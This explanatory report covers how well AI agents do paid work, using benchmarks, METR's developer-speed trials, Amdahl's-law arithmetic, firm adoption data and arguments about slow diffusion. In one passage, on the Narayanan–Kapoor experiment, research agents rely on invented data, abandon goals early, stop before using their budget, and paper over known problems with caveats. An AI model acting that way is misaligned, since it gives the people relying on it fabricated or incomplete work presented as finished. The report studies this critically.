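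At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6% wins and ties. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. That is very fast progress on work people are paid for, and the test had no single correct answer for a model to memorise. But each task comes with the necessary files and a clear request, so the model never has to find out what the client wants.

The Remote Labor Index, published in October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gave almost the opposite result. It contains 240 real freelance projects, including architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The projects took freelancers 29 hours on average, about four times as long as a GDPval task takes. Human evaluators judged that a reasonable client would accept the work of the best agent, Manus, on 2.5% of the projects.

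The two benchmarks were only a month apart, so their results differ mostly because the tests differ. Remote Labor Index projects are longer, and many need 3D models, video or specialist file formats that language models handled badly in 2025. One poor component can also make a whole project fail, while GDPval only requires a result at least as good as another person's. The 2.5% is more than a year old and comes from agents much weaker than Astra or Mythos, so it doesn't measure what agents can do now.

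More recent tests fall between these extremes. The Vals Index covers finance, coding, legal and tax tasks, weighted by each sector's share of US output. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet's most advanced model yet* reports scores of 68.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 67.0% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 63.1% for GPT-6 Astra. The Indian Express' *What is Gemini 4 Argon, Google's new AI model* reports that Argon also leads on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out core business functions from start to finish, but its score of 51.3% means it still fails about half of the tasks.

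Open-ended research is harder still. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published by AI as Normal Technology, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe an experiment in which frontier agents investigated the research questions of two unpublished AI papers. The agents had six days, thousands of dollars of credit and the computing power to do the work. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both.

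The logs from the experiment are more informative than the verdicts. The agents proposed directions that impressed the reviewers but dropped them because of poor or invented data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and stopped after spending less than half their budget. Their automated reviews identified many of the problems the experts later raised, but the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

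Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach to the question. But the failures are the kind that matter at work, because the agents had no scoring program to show them they were on the wrong track. Lee makes the same point about offices, where goals can change mid-project and people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was good.

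### Developers who were slower but felt faster

A model can complete a task without saving anyone time. In 2025, METR tested whether AI saved time for 16 experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

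With AI, the tasks took 19% longer (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. This is a good reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains, including those at AI companies.

It was also a hard test for AI because the developers had about five years of experience with their projects and knew things about the code that no model could see. The result applies to early 2025 models, whose time horizons were about an hour in contractor time, and not to developers or software in general.

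METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published an update in February 2026. Developers from the original study now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result clearly differs from zero, but the original group's estimate moved a long way in the expected direction.

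The experiment had also become difficult to run. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. Those are probably the tasks where AI helps most, so METR thought the true gain was larger than it had measured. For the same reason, a new trial in this form might be impossible with late-2026 agents.

### When only part of the job gets faster

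Coding is only part of a developer's job, so Amdahl's law limits the overall gain. If AI speeds up a share s of the working time by a factor k, the whole job speeds up by

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

| Share of the job AI speeds up | That part runs 2× as fast | 10× as fast | Instantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.14× | 1.29× | 1.33× |
| 50% | 1.33× | 1.82× | 2× |
| 75% | 1.6× | 3.1× | 4× |
| 90% | 1.8× | 5.3× | 10× |

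When AI does only a small share of a job, how good it is matters little. A model that does half the job ten times as fast saves most of the time that an infinitely fast one would.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a gap of this kind in software. As MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026), AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. We can put both numbers into the formula. Activity that is 180% higher means that k is 2.8, and the overall gain is 1.3, so

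1.3 = 1/((1 − s) + s/2.8), which gives s ≈ 0.36

The figures are therefore consistent with coding taking up about a third of the effort behind a release. The rest might go into deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and coordinating. If that other work still took as much effort, even instant coding would raise releases by only 56%.

This calculation is only an illustration, because 180% is the top of a range and more coding activity may not mean faster coding. Developers may accept longer code or start projects they never finish. Releases may also have become larger. But downloads did not rise to match, which suggests that the extra releases weren't worth much more to users.

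Faster coding can also slow down the other steps. Suppose a release takes ten hours: four of coding, three of review and three of planning and testing. AI cuts the coding to 1.4 hours, but the reviewer has to read more code that nobody on the team wrote, so review takes 4.5 hours. The release now takes 8.9 hours, so a 2.8-fold speedup in coding makes the whole release only 12% faster.

He and colleagues found signs of such a drawback in *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), which compares 807 open-source projects that adopted Cursor with similar projects that did not. The adopters produced much more code at first, but the gain faded within about two months. Their code remained more complex and continued to trigger more warnings from automatic checks, and the study links both to slower development later. Careful review could catch much of this, but it would take up more of the time that AI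 was supposed to save. The projects used the tools of 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may write cleaner code.

An internal OpenAI model can produce mathematics papers faster than people can check them, at least where there is no formal proof for a computer to check. OpenAI published a large set of the model's results on 6 October 2026. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that relied on it. OpenAI revised fourteen others that day and made more corrections later in the month.

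AI can also remove a bottleneck. OpenAI's researchers used to bring broken experiments to other teams' office hours. Attendance fell for several of these teams in 2026, and one ended its sessions so it could work on other improvements. OpenAI's staff report that agents excel at this kind of troubleshooting. TechRadar reports that testing experimental tools now takes one day instead of several.

Such changes increase s in the formula. For output to grow exponentially, the share of the work that AI doesn't speed up has to keep shrinking by a constant factor. Increasing s from 50% to 75% raises the ceiling from twofold to fourfold, and increasing it to 87.5% raises the ceiling to eightfold. Better coding alone can't keep shrinking that share, so the agents also have to take over review, planning and coordination. OpenAI's researchers say the agents still lack judgment in this work and produce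 "AI slop".

### How fast firms are adopting AI

Adoption is rising, but much faster by some measures than by others. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports from OpenAI's usage data that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. The share of individual users who asked for at least one task that would take a skilled person more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold.

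The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, based on responses to the same Census Bureau question, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were rolling out agents widely, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. That share would not rise if firms already in the 37% made larger gains, so profits from AI may still have grown.

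The contrast is sharpest between OpenAI, where Codex use is nearly universal, and its customers, whose adoption is "lower and more uneven". Both groups can use the same product, so something other than the models' ability must explain much of the difference. OpenAI's staff understand the tool, face few obstacles to using it and can ask the people who built it for help.

### Why diffusion might stay slow

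Narayanan and Kapoor expected this gap. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will transform the economy, as electricity and the internet did, but over decades. They distinguish four stages: inventing better methods, developing useful products, people and firms adopting those products, and, more slowly, whole industries reorganising around them. Benchmarks mainly measure the early part of this process, while the pace of the later parts depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

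The main historical example is the electric motor. Factories that simply replaced the steam engine with one large motor gained little. The big gains came about 40 years after the first power stations, when owners rebuilt their factories around many small motors, retrained workers and reorganised production. A law firm that adds an AI assistant to its existing process may gain little for the same reason.

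They think several of the obstacles will last even if models improve quickly. Where mistakes are dangerous or expensive, firms and regulators want evidence from real use before they hand over control, and gathering that evidence takes time. Much of what a company knows isn't written down, so a model can't learn it from text. Someone also has to take responsibility when the system is wrong. Faster, Please! similarly doubts that a new autonomy record will by itself persuade American companies to let AI take over.

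The usual reply is that spending already grows exponentially. By Todd's count, the combined revenue of frontier AI companies has been growing more than threefold a year since 2024. Customers would not keep paying several times more each year for tools that don't help them. They also don't need new factory buildings to use AI, because it arrives through software that people already use. Unlike electric motors, AI agents can do some of the integration work themselves, such as connecting databases or rewriting old programs.

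Codex reached most of OpenAI in well under two years, and electric motors never spread through a company that fast. This is a serious objection to basing a timetable for AI on the history of electricity. But an AI developer doesn't have a hospital's regulators or a bank's old systems, so OpenAI's speed is better evidence of what is possible than of what is typical.

Revenue also measures what customers spend on AI rather than what they gain from it. If a developer costs a firm $800 a day and produces 30% more with AI, the extra output is worth about $240 a day, provided each release is worth as much as before. The firm could raise its AI spending on that developer from $10 to $200 a day and still gain more than it spends. The AI company's revenue from the developer would grow twentyfold, while the developer's output would have risen only once, by 30%.

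At OpenAI's median of $2,400 a day, the same firm would lose a lot of money. Revenue can grow for some time as more people use agents and each person uses them more. After that, customers will pay several times more each year only if agents speed up a growing share of the work or do work that firms would not otherwise have paid anyone to do.
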